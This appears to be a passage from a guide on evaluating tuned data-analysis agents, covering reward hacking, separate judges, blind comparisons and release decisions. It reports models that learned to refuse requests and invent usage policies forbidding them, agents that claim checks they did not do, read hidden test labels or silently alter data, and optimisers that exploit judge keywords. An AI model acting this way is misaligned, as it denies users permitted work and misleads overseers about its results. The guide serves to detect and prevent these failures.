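Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it and then declare the refusal appropriate. Until the researchers read the outputs, these judges had seemed to solve the problem, because the models also got high marks from gpt-oss-120b. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. An analysis agent might similarly learn to claim that it has checked every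 figure.

Over-optimisation can start early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with GRPO. Between updates 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL was only 0.007, so a team watching for a large KL would have missed the problem. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger held-out set had fallen by 43 points, and the answers were on average 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

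### Unseen tasks and a separate judge

A test of a tuned agent should start with tasks from sources that played no part in its training. New questions about the training tables aren't enough. Private tables are safer than public ones. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that an agent with a library of tips from public competitions may have access to the winning solutions for its test tasks. Such concerns are one reason the leaderboard of MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions, has paused new submissions.

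The team should then run the tasks with the data files removed. *DSGym* (2026) did this for three benchmarks. Performance fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 40.5% on QRData and 44.4% on DiscoveryBench. If the agent can answer a question without the data, that question is a weak test of its analysis, and the team should drop it.

The next step is to score the tuned agent and the SFT model with a judge that was not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 updates, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a widening gap is a warning that the agent may be learning to please the training judge. The method also records how often the training judge marks a criterion as met but the stronger judge disagrees. Reading those cases can show what the agent is exploiting.

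In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of judges uses the same rubric as the training judge, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's must come from how the judges apply it. This makes the gap easier to interpret, but the comparison can't reveal a bad rubric. For example, if no criterion covers whether the revenue figure is right, every judge may overlook the error.

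### Blind comparisons with the SFT model

Several judges can all overrate a tuned agent's work, so people also need to compare it with the SFT model's work without knowing which is which. Comparing the tuned agent with the model from before SFT would credit DPO or GRPO with improvements that came from SFT.

An earlier check of the judge can't replace this comparison, because a judge that scores one model's runs accurately may still misjudge an agent trained to raise its scores. *DSAEval* (2026), for example, validated its judging against people on 641 runs, all from Gemini 3 Pro.

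Suppose people prefer the tuned agent's output in 58 of 100 comparisons, leaving out ties. The 95% confidence interval is:

0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100) = 0.58 ± 0.097

If an agent wins 58 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 48% to 68%. That includes 50%, so the test doesn't show a preference. With 400 comparisons and the same win rate, the interval is about 53% to 63%, which does show one.

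If the true preference rate is 58%, a test with 100 comparisons would detect the preference only about a third of the time, and the team would need about 300 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it. At the earlier estimate of $30 per comparison, 400 comparisons would cost $12,000.

The formula also assumes the comparisons are independent. If four people each judge the same 100 pairs and their answers have a correlation of 0.4, the 400 judgements give only as much information as about 180 independent ones. The interval widens to about 51% to 65%, so adding tasks is usually better than adding raters.

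### Correctness and training seeds

The team should score correctness separately from appearance, using a program where possible to recalculate the figures from the original file. Suppose the SFT model gets the figures right on 320 of 400 tasks and the tuned agent on 300. To check whether this difference could be chance, the team should look at the tasks that only one of them got right. If only the SFT model got 50 tasks right and only the tuned agent got another 30 right, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The 58% preference would then be for more attractive reports with more errors. In *Better Call Reward*, the split was much more lopsided, with 141 answers going from right to wrong during training and only four going from wrong to right.

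Results also vary between training seeds. Suppose the team trains with four seeds, runs 100 comparisons for each, and gets win rates of 66%, 62%, 58% and 46%. The average is 58%, and the 95% interval for the training method's average win rate is about 44% to 72%. A narrower interval of 53% to 63% applies only to the average of these four models. If the team picks the best of the four for release, it should test that model again on new tasks, because its 66% is probably partly luck.

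### Reading the runs

An agent can damage the data and still give the correct answer. *Benchmarking Data Science Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DSEval, which was created partly to catch this. It checks both the answer and whether the agent's code changed any existing variable unnecessarily. In one example, the task is to find the most dangerous decade in a table of US crimes, and the code adds a column of totals to the original table.

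In *Benchmarking Data Science Agents*, such silent changes caused a large share of failures for only one agent, Code Interpreter API. It passed 58.4% of 202 coding questions, or 68.3% if changes to the data are ignored, so those changes account for about 24% of its failures. The share was 7% or less for every other agent and question set in the comparison.

These agents used GPT-3.5, so current ones may do better. But the figures undercount silent changes, because DSEval records one as the cause of a failure only if it finds nothing else wrong.

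Errors can also affect later questions. When DSEval carried them over from one question to the next, the pass rate of another agent, Jupyter-AI, fell from 78.6% to 55.1% on one set of exercises. The drop reflects all kinds of error, but it is a good reason to test agents on several linked questions.

A program can compare the tables before and after each turn and flag changes that the task didn't call for. Other faults can be found only by reading the run. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, language models read every run and people check each suspected exploit. They count an exploit only if the commands show its purpose, because models differ in how much of their reasoning is visible.

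Reviewers also need to know what the agent is allowed to do. Under the rules in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an agent may run the evaluator it was given and read the visible scores, but reading the hidden test set's labels counts as a violation. For statistical work, reviewers should count the tests the agent ran and compare that number with the number it reported.

### What to do with the results

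| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The agent reads hidden labels or invents figures | Stop the release |
| The agent makes more errors or silent data changes than the SFT model | Stop the release, even if people prefer its reports |
| People prefer the SFT model's work | Stop the release |
| People show no clear preference | Keep the SFT model, or collect more comparisons |
| Human ratings rose and then fell during training | Return to the best checkpoint, or retrain with fewer updates |
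| Some seeds improve and others collapse | Find the fault in the training log, fix it and retrain |
| The agent improves only on familiar sources | Retrain on more varied tasks |
| The training score rises but human ratings never do | Change the reward |
| Several seeds learn the same exploit | Change the reward |

Rewording the judge's instructions may not be enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser began to exploit a judge's response to certain keywords. Stricter score definitions, caps on the score for known defects and step-by-step checks didn't solve the problem. When the researchers tried tuning the judge, it fitted the ten cases they used for tuning better than it fitted human judgement in general.

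A team can instead retrain the judge on new human labels for the agent's latest outputs. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round of retraining helps less than the one before. If a program can check something, such as whether a figure in the report matches the table, it is safer to have the program score it than the judge.

Clear instructions can also help. When Chen and colleagues explicitly banned the use of evaluation labels, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 100% to 8.3%, or one run in 12. They didn't train the agents, though, and training on a reward that favours cheating could undo the instruction's effect. During training, it is safer to keep the labels out of the sandbox.
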